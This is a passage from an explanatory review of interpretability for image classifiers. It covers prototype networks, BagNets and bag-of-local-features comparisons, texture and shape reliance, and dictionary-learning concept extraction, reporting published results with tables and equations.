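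Nakka and Salzmann used the pictures of visual words to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A second network compared the input with the picture of its most active word and flagged pairs that seemed to show different classes. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored between 0.96 and nearly 1 against four attacks, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker with full access to the detector could defeat it until they trained it on such attacks. The detector's success shows that the most active word usually changes when the classifier's answer does, as expected when each word comes from one class and the answer depends only on the words.

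ProtoPNet, the network introduced in *This Looks Like That*, uses image parts to classify. It compares the activation vector at every position with a set of learned vectors called prototypes. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity in the image, then calculates the class scores from these values. Each prototype belongs to one class, and training pushes it away from images of other classes. Training also moves each prototype onto the nearest activation vector from a training image of its class, so a real image patch can always be shown for it.

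Xiao, Ding and Liu (2022), in *Learnable Visual Words for Interpretable Image Recognition*, noticed how closely prototypes resemble visual words. They removed the rule that pushes prototypes away from other classes, so that classes could share words. They kept ProtoPNet's clustering loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

$$L_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k}\min_{u}\lVert f_u(x_i)-c_k\rVert^2$$

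Here *N* is the number of training images. The k-means objective sums the distances over all positions, but this loss counts only the closest match in each image. An image's loss can therefore be low if one patch matches a word well, even if the rest of the image is far from every word.

Sharing words between classes makes it possible to describe animals the network has never seen. When Xiao and colleagues showed a network a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, it matched the face and mane to words from lions and the stripes to a word from tigers. It matched a tapir's ear to a rhinoceros, its body to a sheep and its face to an elephant.

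They also wanted the words to respond to the same regions as the original network, a ResNet-34. They used Grad-CAM to map the regions that supported the network's prediction, combined the heatmaps of the ten best-matching words into a second map, and penalised the squared difference between the two. To measure the overlap, they kept the highest-valued half of each map and divided the area the halves shared by the area that either covered. The table shows the accuracy and this overlap score.

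| Collection | ResNet-34 accuracy | Accuracy with words | Overlap without alignment | Overlap with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (10 kinds of object) | 87.40% | 89.75% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Oxford Flowers | 98.17% | 91.81% | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Oxford Pets | 92.28% | 86.20% | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Stanford Dogs | 79.03% | 73.81% | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Food-101 | 81.60% | 76.33% | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| AWA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 93.66% | 90.85% | 0.25 | 0.78 |

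The word version was less accurate on five of the six collections. Alignment itself was not to blame, since it usually improved accuracy slightly.

The higher overlap after alignment shows that the training worked on new images, but it is not independent evidence that the words explain the original network, because training directly reduced the difference between the same two heatmaps that the score compares. The low scores without alignment are more informative. Two unrelated maps would score about a third, because if each selects half of the image, the two halves would share about a quarter of it and together cover three quarters. Without alignment, the words scored below a third on five collections, so the new network's best-matching words generally lay outside the regions that Grad-CAM had highlighted in the original.

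Even perfect overlap would show only that both networks respond to the same places, since one might use the colour of a flower and the other the shape of its petals. Alignment could also hide a feature that the classifier uses. In a photograph of a Greek salad, the prototypes of three earlier methods responded to the edge of the plate, which Xiao and colleagues considered a poor explanation. But those prototypes helped determine their own networks' scores, so if the plate affected the answer, a faithful explanation should include it.

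### Does the new network explain the old one?

Training a network with a word layer produces a new classifier, which may rely on different evidence from the original. On Oxford Flowers, the accuracies in the table differ by 6.36 percentage points, so the two networks must disagree on at least 6.36% of the images. Networks with similar accuracy may also disagree often. On CIFAR-10, the two networks tested by Nakka and Salzmann could disagree on anywhere from 0.4% to 24.5% of the images, depending on how many mistakes they shared. Even when two classifiers give the same answer, one may be relying on the horse and the other on the copyright tag.

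This objection matters a great deal to an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use. It doesn't affect someone who will replace the old network with the new one, because the new network's words do determine its scores.

In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem by keeping most of the original network fixed. They learn a vocabulary from its last activations, then replace only the final classification layer with one that uses the words. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with this new layer reached 77.86% accuracy, compared with 80.85% for the original. They also tested the original final layer after replacing each activation vector with its nearest word. With 500 words for photographs of 200 bird species, the original layer was 1.44 percentage points less accurate than the new one. Larger vocabularies generally improved the original layer's accuracy, because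 the words could approximate the activations more closely.

A vocabulary can preserve accuracy and still be too large to read. In another test on the birds, accuracy was 87.76% when each class could use all the words, but only 67.21% when Janusz and colleagues restricted each class to its ten most important ones. Further training with the smaller set raised accuracy to 86.07%, but changed the model again.

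For many networks, it's possible to calculate word contributions without training anything. Networks such as ResNet-50 average their last activation vectors over the *U* positions and then apply a linear layer. If *v* is that layer's list of weights for a class, hard assignment splits the original score into

$$s=b+\sum_k \frac{y_k}{U}\,v\cdot c_k+\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}v\cdot\bigl(f_u-c_{q_u}\bigr)$$

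where *q<sub>u</sub>* is the word at position *u*. The middle sum gives one contribution per word. The last term is the part of the score that the words miss, because activation vectors differ from the centres of their clusters. If this remainder is small compared with the gap between the top two classes, the words account for the decision well. If it's large, the explanation has left out something that matters. This works only for words from the last layer and for vectors that have not been scaled to length one.

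*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) also leaves the original predictions unchanged, but it splits the weights instead of the activations. It divides a class's weights *v* into several prototypes. These do not account for all of *v* at first, so the method adds a share of the remainder to each one. The prototypes then add up to *v*, and their contributions add up to the original score. This makes the explanation complete, but part of each contribution may come from something the prototype's pictures don't show. According to *OPAL* (2026), a method called EPIC also keeps the predictions intact, by applying a reversible transformation to the last layer's channels.

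### When closeness in activation space is misleading

A word can determine the classifier's score even when the patches used to illustrate it are misleading. Showing people a word's typical patches helps only if patches with similar activation vectors also look similar to them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, studied ProtoPNets trained to recognise 200 bird species and found both patches that looked different despite having similar vectors and patches that looked alike despite having dissimilar ones.

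In one experiment, researchers started with images where a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the bird's head. They then added noise too faint for people to notice, calculated to move the match elsewhere. The network now matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, in one case with a higher similarity than before. It still identified the species correctly, so only the explanation was wrong.

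This attack required carefully designed noise, which ordinary photographs don't contain. In the other, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training images of half the species and left the others alone, as might happen if a collection combined photographs from two sources. The networks closely matched compressed test images of the affected species to sensible prototypes. The similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look nearly the same to people. Accuracy fell too, so the networks had been using traces of the compression to recognise the species. A person who saw the prototype would have called it "head" or "wing" and missed the role of compression.

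*Birds look like cars* (2025) made a similar point by giving a bird classifier prototypes from photographs of cars. Ordinary training with car prototypes lowered accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average, but an additional stage of training recovered about 9 of those points. One prototype linked birds and cars through the colour orange. These results show that good accuracy is weak evidence that the prototypes make sense. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often one arises by itself.

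Milder mismatches occur in ordinary training. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a prototype that responded to both the head and the wing of a bird. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy. Purity measures how consistently a prototype falls on the same labelled part. The words in *ProtoQuant* had a purity of 0.47 on the same bird dataset, although purity depends partly on how fine the network's grid is.

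These experiments all used trained prototypes, and k-means clusters in an unmodified network may behave differently. The patches in the 2015 study of vehicle parts usually looked alike. But k-means uses the same kind of distance, so a hidden cue such as compression could affect its clusters too. A researcher can check for such a cue by compressing, blurring or recolouring a word's patches and seeing whether they keep the same label.

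### Logical formulas over named objects

Another approach starts with objects that people have already labelled, so it requires neither retraining nor naming clusters. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, blur everything in an image except a chosen set of objects and run the original network on the result. If the class score is at least 95% of its original value, the set is sufficient. They look for minimal sufficient sets, where removing any object would drop the score below that threshold. One photograph of a living room might have several, such as "sofa" and "wall and table".

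Checking every combination would take too long, so the search adds one object at a time and continues with the three most promising sets at each stage. A second algorithm then combines the results for a whole class. It repeatedly chooses the set that explains the most remaining images, until it has covered them all. The result is a logical formula in which sets are joined by "or", and the objects in each set by "and". The formula for "bedroom" begins

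$$\text{bed}\;\lor\;(\text{wall}\land\text{bed})\;\lor\;(\text{wall}\land\text{background})\;\lor\;\dots$$

The sets "bed" and "wall and bed" both appear because a bed alone was sufficient in 26% of bedroom images, while another 25% required the wall as well. In ordinary logic, the second set would be redundant. For bedrooms and streets, 20 sets covered about 85% of new images.

Formulas for different classes can overlap, so Vasu and colleagues also made an ordered list of rules for all the classes, in which the first matching rule determines the answer. The table shows how often this list matched the network's decision. It also shows the average fraction of the class score that remained when they removed all the objects in the explanation, and when they kept only one sufficient set. ADE20K contains indoor and outdoor scenes with labelled objects, and Pascal-Parts contains objects with labelled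 parts.

| Collection | Network | Decisions matched | Score without the objects | Score with one set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 0.34 | 0.96 |

The scores in the last column had to be high, because the search accepts only sets that keep at least 95% of the score. The other columns are harder tests. Removing the objects eliminated most of the score, but the transformer, ViT-B, kept about a third of it, so it must also have been using something else. The rule lists also did not match about a quarter of decisions on scenes and nearly half on objects. A set that is sufficient for one image may not be a reliable rule for others, since many rooms have a wall and a floor.

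Blurring adds further uncertainty because the network may still recognise a blurred bed, which could explain why a wall alone was apparently sufficient for 4% of bedrooms. Blurred images also differ from the photographs the network was trained on. Vasu and colleagues plan to replace blurring with a generative model that erases objects and fills in the background.

The formulas can contain only concepts that someone has labelled. If the annotators had marked horses, riders and fences but no copyright tags, the search could not have found the shortcut in the horse classifier. Visual words could remove this limitation, since the same test works if the researcher blurs everything except the patches of certain words. The explanation could then include a tag that nobody had thought to label, but someone would again have to decide what the word means.

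## How much of a network's behaviour a bag of local features reproduces

A bag of visual words discards position, so no list of word contributions can fully explain a classifier that recognises a car only when the wheels are below the windows. One way to test how much this matters is to build a classifier that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts and measure how well it performs.

### BagNets

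Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built such classifiers by modifying ResNet-50. They replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position, so the network stays deep but has a small receptive field. They trained three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, named after the width of the receptive field in pixels. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image, and a 17-pixel patch about 0.6%.

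A BagNet turns each patch into an activation vector of 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier converts this vector into evidence for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the average over all patches is the class's logit. If *f<sub>u</sub>* is the vector at position *u*, *U* the number of positions, *v* the list of weights for a class and *b* a constant, the logit is

$$s=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\bigl(v\cdot f_u+b\bigr)=v\cdot\Bigl(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}f_u\Bigr)+b$$

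Classifying every patch and then averaging (the first expression) gives the same score as averaging the vectors and then classifying once (the second), because both steps are linear. Each patch therefore contributes exactly (*v*·*f<sub>u</sub>* + *b*)/*U* to the score, whatever the rest of the image contains, and the order of the patches makes no difference.

An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with these two steps, but its final receptive fields are too wide for us to attribute a contribution to one small patch. We can do so in a BagNet, although neighbouring patches overlap and the contribution of a single pixel is less clear. The equation doesn't explain why a patch counts as evidence for a class, since a deep network still computes that evidence.

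Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, and BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. The best bag-of-features classifiers from before deep learning had reached about 75%. The loss of accuracy looks larger if only the highest-scoring class counts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports 61.3% for BagNet-33 on this measure, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet-50 that Meynen and colleagues tested. The gap reflects two limits of BagNet-33, which can't use the arrangement of features or any single feature wider than 33 pixels.

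### Fingers as evidence for a fish

To see what BagNets had learned, Brendel and Bethge collected the image patches that gave the most evidence for each class. Some of the strongest patches for the tench, a large freshwater fish, showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers usually hold a tench up for the camera, so fingers are a good clue. Text was strong evidence for book jackets, which led to confusion with T-shirts and websites. Strong evidence for grooms came from the place where a suit meets the neck, which also appears in photographs of many other classes.

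The patches can also explain mistakes. Both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 classified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple. BagNet-33's strongest patches showed the edges of sliced green cucumber, which look like apple when seen alone. VGG-16 may have made the mistake for the same reason, but BagNet-33's patches don't prove this.

*Patch Shortcuts* (2021) uses BagNets as stand-ins in this way. It searches for patches that strongly support a class, such as "car", but show something else, and then builds test images to check them. Searching with a BagNet is much faster than rerunning an ordinary network with a different part of the image covered each time.

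### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

Brendel and Bethge first compared the logits of BagNets with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. Because two classifiers can give similar scores for different reasons, Brendel and Bethge also tested how ordinary networks respond to changes in the image.

One test used photographs scrambled by a texture-synthesis algorithm. For each pair of channels in a network's hidden layers, the algorithm multiplies the two activations at every position and averages the products over the image. It then generates a new image with nearly the same averages. This preserves many local patterns but not the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although the scrambled images are much harder for people to recognise. The test favours the network somewhat, because the algorithm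 preserves statistics of a network's activations and not whatever people use. The algorithm also doesn't work well for ResNets and DenseNets, so the result may not apply to them.

The second test checks whether the effects of separate changes add up. Let *ℓ*(*x*) be the logit for image *x*, and let each *δ<sub>i</sub>* be a change to a different part of it. In a BagNet, if the changed parts are further apart than the width of a patch,

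$$\ell(x)-\ell\Bigl(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Bigr)=\sum_i\bigl[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\bigr]$$

If covering either wheel of a bicycle lowers a BagNet's bicycle logit by 3, covering both must lower it by 6. In a network that needs only one visible wheel, the logit might fall by 0.5 when either is covered and by 6 when both are. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

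The researchers divided images into square patches and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, covering about a quarter of the image. They covered these patches one at a time and then all at once, and calculated the correlation between the sum of the separate effects and the combined effect. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction. Correlation is a forgiving measure here, because it would be perfect even if the combined effect were always exactly twice the sum of the separate effects.

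Finally, they tested whether BagNets and ordinary networks depend on the same parts of an image. They covered the 100 most important squares of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and measured the probability the network still gave to its original answer. The table compares squares chosen from BagNet heatmaps with those chosen by DeepLIFT, the best of four methods that calculate a heatmap from the tested network itself. Lower values mean that the covered squares mattered more.

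| Network tested | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.423 |

BagNet-17 did best for all four networks, even though its heatmaps used no information about those networks. This is good evidence that the networks rely on the same parts of the image as BagNet-17. They may use those parts differently, since an eye could be evidence by itself or only because it is above a nose. The three deeper networks kept more of their original probability, which fits with their stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

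Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks trained on ImageNet use a strategy at least partly similar to a bag of features, and that VGG-16's strategy is particularly close.

### What a BagNet lacks without words

A BagNet has no vocabulary of visual words. Brendel and Bethge considered adding one through a sparse code for each patch, but they saw no benefit for interpretability, by which they meant how the evidence from patches combines into a decision. Averaging the patches' evidence already makes this clear. However, someone still had to look at the top patches for the tench class to notice that many showed fingers. A vocabulary could do much of this sorting across 1,000 classes and show which classes share a pattern.

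One experiment with BagNet-33 suggests that simple counts would work fairly well. Each patch's evidence for a class was replaced with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a class's score depended only on how many patches passed. With some thresholds, top-5 accuracy was within 3–4 percentage points of normal. But a patch could still pass for several classes at once, whereas hard assignment would give it a single word, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost by using a vocabulary.

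A BagNet would be a convenient network for building a bag of visual words, because its receptive field is so small that the patch shown for a word contains everything that could have affected the activation vector. *This actually looks like that* (2024) uses this property in a version of ProtoPNet, replacing the usual network with a BagNet so that every prototype represents a patch of the same small size.

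### Texture or local shape?

The BagNet results appeared at about the same time as another influential claim, that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. Geirhos and colleagues had tested this with "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 1,280 images were made from 160 shape images and 48 texture images. If a classifier names the shape *n<sub>s</sub>* times and the texture *n<sub>t</sub>* times, its shape bias is *n<sub>s</sub>*/(*n<sub>s</sub>* + *n<sub>t</sub>*). People name the shape about 95% of the time, whereas a standard ResNet-50 names the texture 70–80% of the time.

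Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the benchmark exaggerates this difference. The "texture" often contains recognisable pieces of the original object and fills the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Doshi and colleagues found support for the point about backgrounds, as shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks when they removed the texture outside the object.

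Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting shape and texture in conflict. They cut photographs into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail while preserving edges to reduce texture, and removed colour. They used 800 photographs from 16 broad categories and also tested 20 people. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered images.

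| Classifier | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues interpret the large drop for 6×6 tiles as evidence that the networks rely on local shape, such as the outline of a part. Modern training reduced the drop considerably in ResNet-50, so the architecture alone did not cause it. The researchers caution that some training methods alter images in ways that resemble the test, which could have made the test easier for those networks.

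The drop in accuracy does not necessarily count against the idea that these networks resemble BagNets, because shuffling tiles also cuts through parts. Each tile of a 6×6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one tile. Shuffling would therefore change almost every patch that BagNet-33 uses, so BagNet-33 could also lose a lot of accuracy.

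Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise a different objection. Shuffling may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing does. To make the comparison fairer, they described images with hand-designed features and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

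$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Researchers compared blurring, which removes texture, with smoothly bending the image, which distorts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape. The five transformers generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks under both alterations.

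This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but the two groups also altered the images in different ways. Bending leaves many small parts recognisable, while shuffling cuts through them, and blurring removes some edges along with texture. The damage score also depends on the chosen features, which may differ from those a network uses. It is therefore still unclear how much networks rely on texture and how much on local shape.

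The features a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour. The dispute over texture and shape matters less for visual words, since a small patch can contain both the texture of feathers and the outline of a beak, and a bag would keep both. A bag does lose the arrangement of parts that are further apart, and measuring how much a network relies on that arrangement requires a different test.

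### The cost of losing the arrangement

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, shuffled activation vectors instead of pixels to avoid cutting through parts. They trained networks with receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels wide, froze them, and trained a second network on the grid of vectors they produced, once in the correct order and once with the positions scrambled.

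On ImageNet and a collection of animal photographs, the second network improved accuracy slightly when the vectors were in order and not at all when they were scrambled. The improvement with ordered vectors was much larger on hand-drawn sketches, which have outlines but no texture. So convolutional networks can learn to use arrangement, but doing so helps little on ordinary photographs. Even within ImageNet, some classes depended on arrangement much more than others.

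Doshi and colleagues devised a harsher test with "visual anagrams". They used an image generator to make 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores a point only if it recognises both. A bag of visual words that described each tile separately would be identical for the two images, so no classifier using it could score. A BagNet's patches can straddle the joins between tiles, which might have helped it tell the two images apart, but all three BagNets scored below 6%, close to the 1.2% expected from guessing.

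| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 16.7% of the anagram pairs. The two ViT-B/16 networks scored very differently despite having almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, so training evidently matters a great deal, and being a transformer is not enough for a high score. Training ResNets on images with altered textures raised their shape bias on the cue-conflict test but did little to improve their anagram scores.

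Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in individual layers of DINOv2. Limiting each patch to information from patches one or two steps away sharply lowered the anagram score, especially in the middle layers. Limiting it to more distant patches had little effect. DINOv2 therefore seems to recognise the anagrams by combining information across long distances.

Anagrams show what a network can do when only the arrangement of parts distinguishes the images. In normal photographs, different kinds of object rarely have the same parts, so a network may need arrangement much less. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, estimated how much it matters in photographs by training a small vision transformer with and without attention. Without attention, the network processes each patch independently and averages the resulting vectors at the end, much as a BagNet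 does. This version reached 69.2% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 78.2% for the full transformer, and the two usually gave similar class probabilities.

The version without attention is not quite a bag, because each patch still includes information about its position in the image. The model could learn, for example, that a blue patch is more likely to be sky near the top. Murphy also trained versions in which attention was allowed but penalised. The first attention to appear under the strictest limit indicated whether a patch's pattern was repeated elsewhere in the image, which is closer to counting than to recognising an arrangement.

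Giving a trained transformer false information about position has a much larger effect. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to isolate about 20 features in each network that represent a patch's row and column. They swapped these features between patches while leaving the pixels unchanged. In three classifiers, this lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than a control that took the features from the same position in another image. The control had almost no effect. The classifiers clearly use position, but the drop probably overstates what a network would lose if it were trained without position information, because these classifiers had never encountered contradictory positions during training.

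The 2019 result about accuracy still holds, since small patches contain enough evidence to classify most ImageNet photographs. The broader claim that ordinary networks work like bags of features fits VGG-16 much better than it fits DINOv2 or SigLIP. Anyone using visual words on those newer networks should first shuffle the activation vectors or apply the additivity test. If rearrangement alone changes the class score a lot, word counts will miss part of the explanation.

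### Patch-limited networks in medicine

A network that adds up evidence from patches suits diseases that leave small, scattered signs. *Patchnet* (2017), which predates BagNets, proposed averaging patch predictions, partly for medical use, and noted that smaller patches give finer explanations but more errors.

The best-tested example is a screening system for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a BagNet with 33-pixel patches on retinal photographs, adding a penalty that kept most of the heatmap close to zero. Its accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.4% for a ResNet-50, but it detected fewer diseased eyes (70.9% against 76.5%). On ten external datasets, its accuracy ranged from about 10 percentage points below the ResNet-50's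 to 9 points above.

About 94% of the regions that the BagNet highlighted to explain its predictions contained a lesion marked by an ophthalmologist, compared with 66% for a standard heatmap method applied to the ResNet-50. Six ophthalmologists then graded images with an accuracy of 61% unaided, 76% when they saw the BagNet's prediction, and 79% when they also saw boxes around the most suspicious patches. The boxes added little accuracy, but they reduced the average time per image from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds. Three of the six ophthalmologists also co-wrote the study, so an independent trial would be useful.

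Results for other kinds of medical image are mixed. *Deep Learning Under the Microscope* (2019) reports that a modified BagNet outperformed a ResNet-50 by 2–5% on tissue slides. In *Is Texture Predictive for Age and Sex in Brain MRI?* (2019), networks with small receptive fields matched those with larger ones fairly closely at predicting age and sex, but the small-field networks' local predictions were harder to interpret than the original BagNet heatmaps. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that their system may explain advanced retinopathy poorly, because the lesions can cover large parts of the retina.

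## One word per patch, or a mixture of several

A receptive field on the side of a car can contain both a wheel and a window. Hard assignment labels such a patch as one or the other, unless k-means has formed a third word for the combination. Other methods describe the patch's activation vector as a mixture, such as some wheel plus some window. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that k-means and the main mixture methods all solve versions of the same problem, dictionary learning.

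### One formula with different constraints

Suppose a matrix *A* holds one activation vector per row and one channel per column. Dictionary learning approximates it by the product of two smaller matrices:

$$(U^*,V^*)=\arg\min_{U,V}\;\lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript *F* mean that we square every entry of the difference and add up the results. Each column of *V*, the dictionary, is a direction in activation space, which these papers call a concept. Each row of *U* contains the codes of one activation vector, which are the amounts of each concept it contains. (*U* no longer stands for the number of positions.) For a single vector *a* with codes *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u<sub>k</sub>*, the approximation is

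$$a\approx u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_kv_k$$

The methods differ in what they allow *U* and *V* to contain:

- **K-means** allows one code of 1 per vector and sets the rest to 0. The approximation is then the centre of the nearest word, and the formula becomes the total squared distance that k-means minimises.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** requires the directions to be perpendicular and of length one. The codes can be any numbers, including negative ones.
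- **Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so it can only add concepts together.
- **A sparse autoencoder** uses a small neural network to calculate the codes, and at most a fixed number of them, *K*, can differ from zero for each vector. (In this section, *K* is that limit and *k* is the size of the dictionary.)

For example, a layer with two channels might give the vector (1, 0) for a patch showing only a wheel and (0, 1) for one showing only a window. A patch halfway between them would give (0.5, 0.5). The table assumes that every method except PCA has learned the wheel and window directions, and that the sparse autoencoder finds the best codes its constraints allow.

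| Method | Codes | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, *K* = 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| Sparse autoencoder, *K* = 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| NMF | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| PCA | (0.71, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

K-means could equally have assigned the label "window", since the two centres are the same distance away. The label is "wheel" at (0.51, 0.49) and "window" at (0.49, 0.51), so a tiny change in the image can change the label.

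PCA also reconstructs the vector perfectly, but its directions are harder to name. If the collection contains equal numbers of wheels and windows and some patches halfway between, PCA's directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A wheel has the codes (0.71, 0.71) and a window has (0.71, −0.71), so the directions mean something like "wheel or window" and "wheel rather than window". Negative codes can also produce reconstructions with negative activations, which are impossible in a layer that sets negative values to zero.

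Soft assignment differs slightly from a mixture because it divides one label between words, so a patch's weights have to add up to one. Soft assignment and NMF would both give the halfway patch half of each word. But soft assignment would also give half of each to a patch with a strong wheel and a strong window, at (1, 1), while NMF would give that patch the codes (1, 1), showing that both patterns are fully present.

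### Reconstruction, sparsity and stability

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. Reconstruction error is relative to the size of the activations. To measure stability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images and matched them up. Lower numbers are better in every column except "codes equal to zero", where a higher number means a person has fewer concepts to consider for each image.

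| Method | Reconstruction error | Codes equal to zero | Change between subsets | Distance of reconstructions from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The methods ranked in the same order on the first three columns for the other two networks. PCA necessarily had the best reconstruction, because by a standard theorem no other method with the same number of directions can do better. Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise, although k-means was sparser and more stable. Better reconstruction is useful only if people can understand the concepts, and this comparison did not test that on people.

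### ICE and CRAFT

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, applies NMF to the activation vectors at all positions of the last convolutional layer, using images from one class. It is "invertible" because it can turn the codes back into activations and pass them through the rest of the network. Comparing the new prediction with the original measures what the explanation has lost.

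In a network such as ResNet-50, the class score is the sum of one contribution per concept and a remainder. The score splits the same way for visual words, but with word proportions instead of average codes. Zhang and colleagues used 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA matched the original predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With at least 30 concepts, replacing the activations with NMF or PCA reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

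For the human test, 157 people each saw concepts from one method and one network. They looked at an image with a highlighted concept and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class, each illustrated with five images. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
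| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

PCA was clearly harder to understand than NMF in all three settings, despite its better reconstructions. NMF scored higher than k-means every time, but the difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People's one- or two-word descriptions of the concepts agreed about as well for k-means as for NMF. This is the most direct human comparison of visual words with mixtures here, since the k-means version clustered the same activation vectors, but it gives only weak support for mixtures.

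*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to crops of images instead. ACE's grey padding can affect the activations, so CRAFT enlarges a rectangular crop to fill the network's input. Many networks are trained on similar crops. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions to get one vector per crop, then factorises these vectors. The crops come from images that the network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly.

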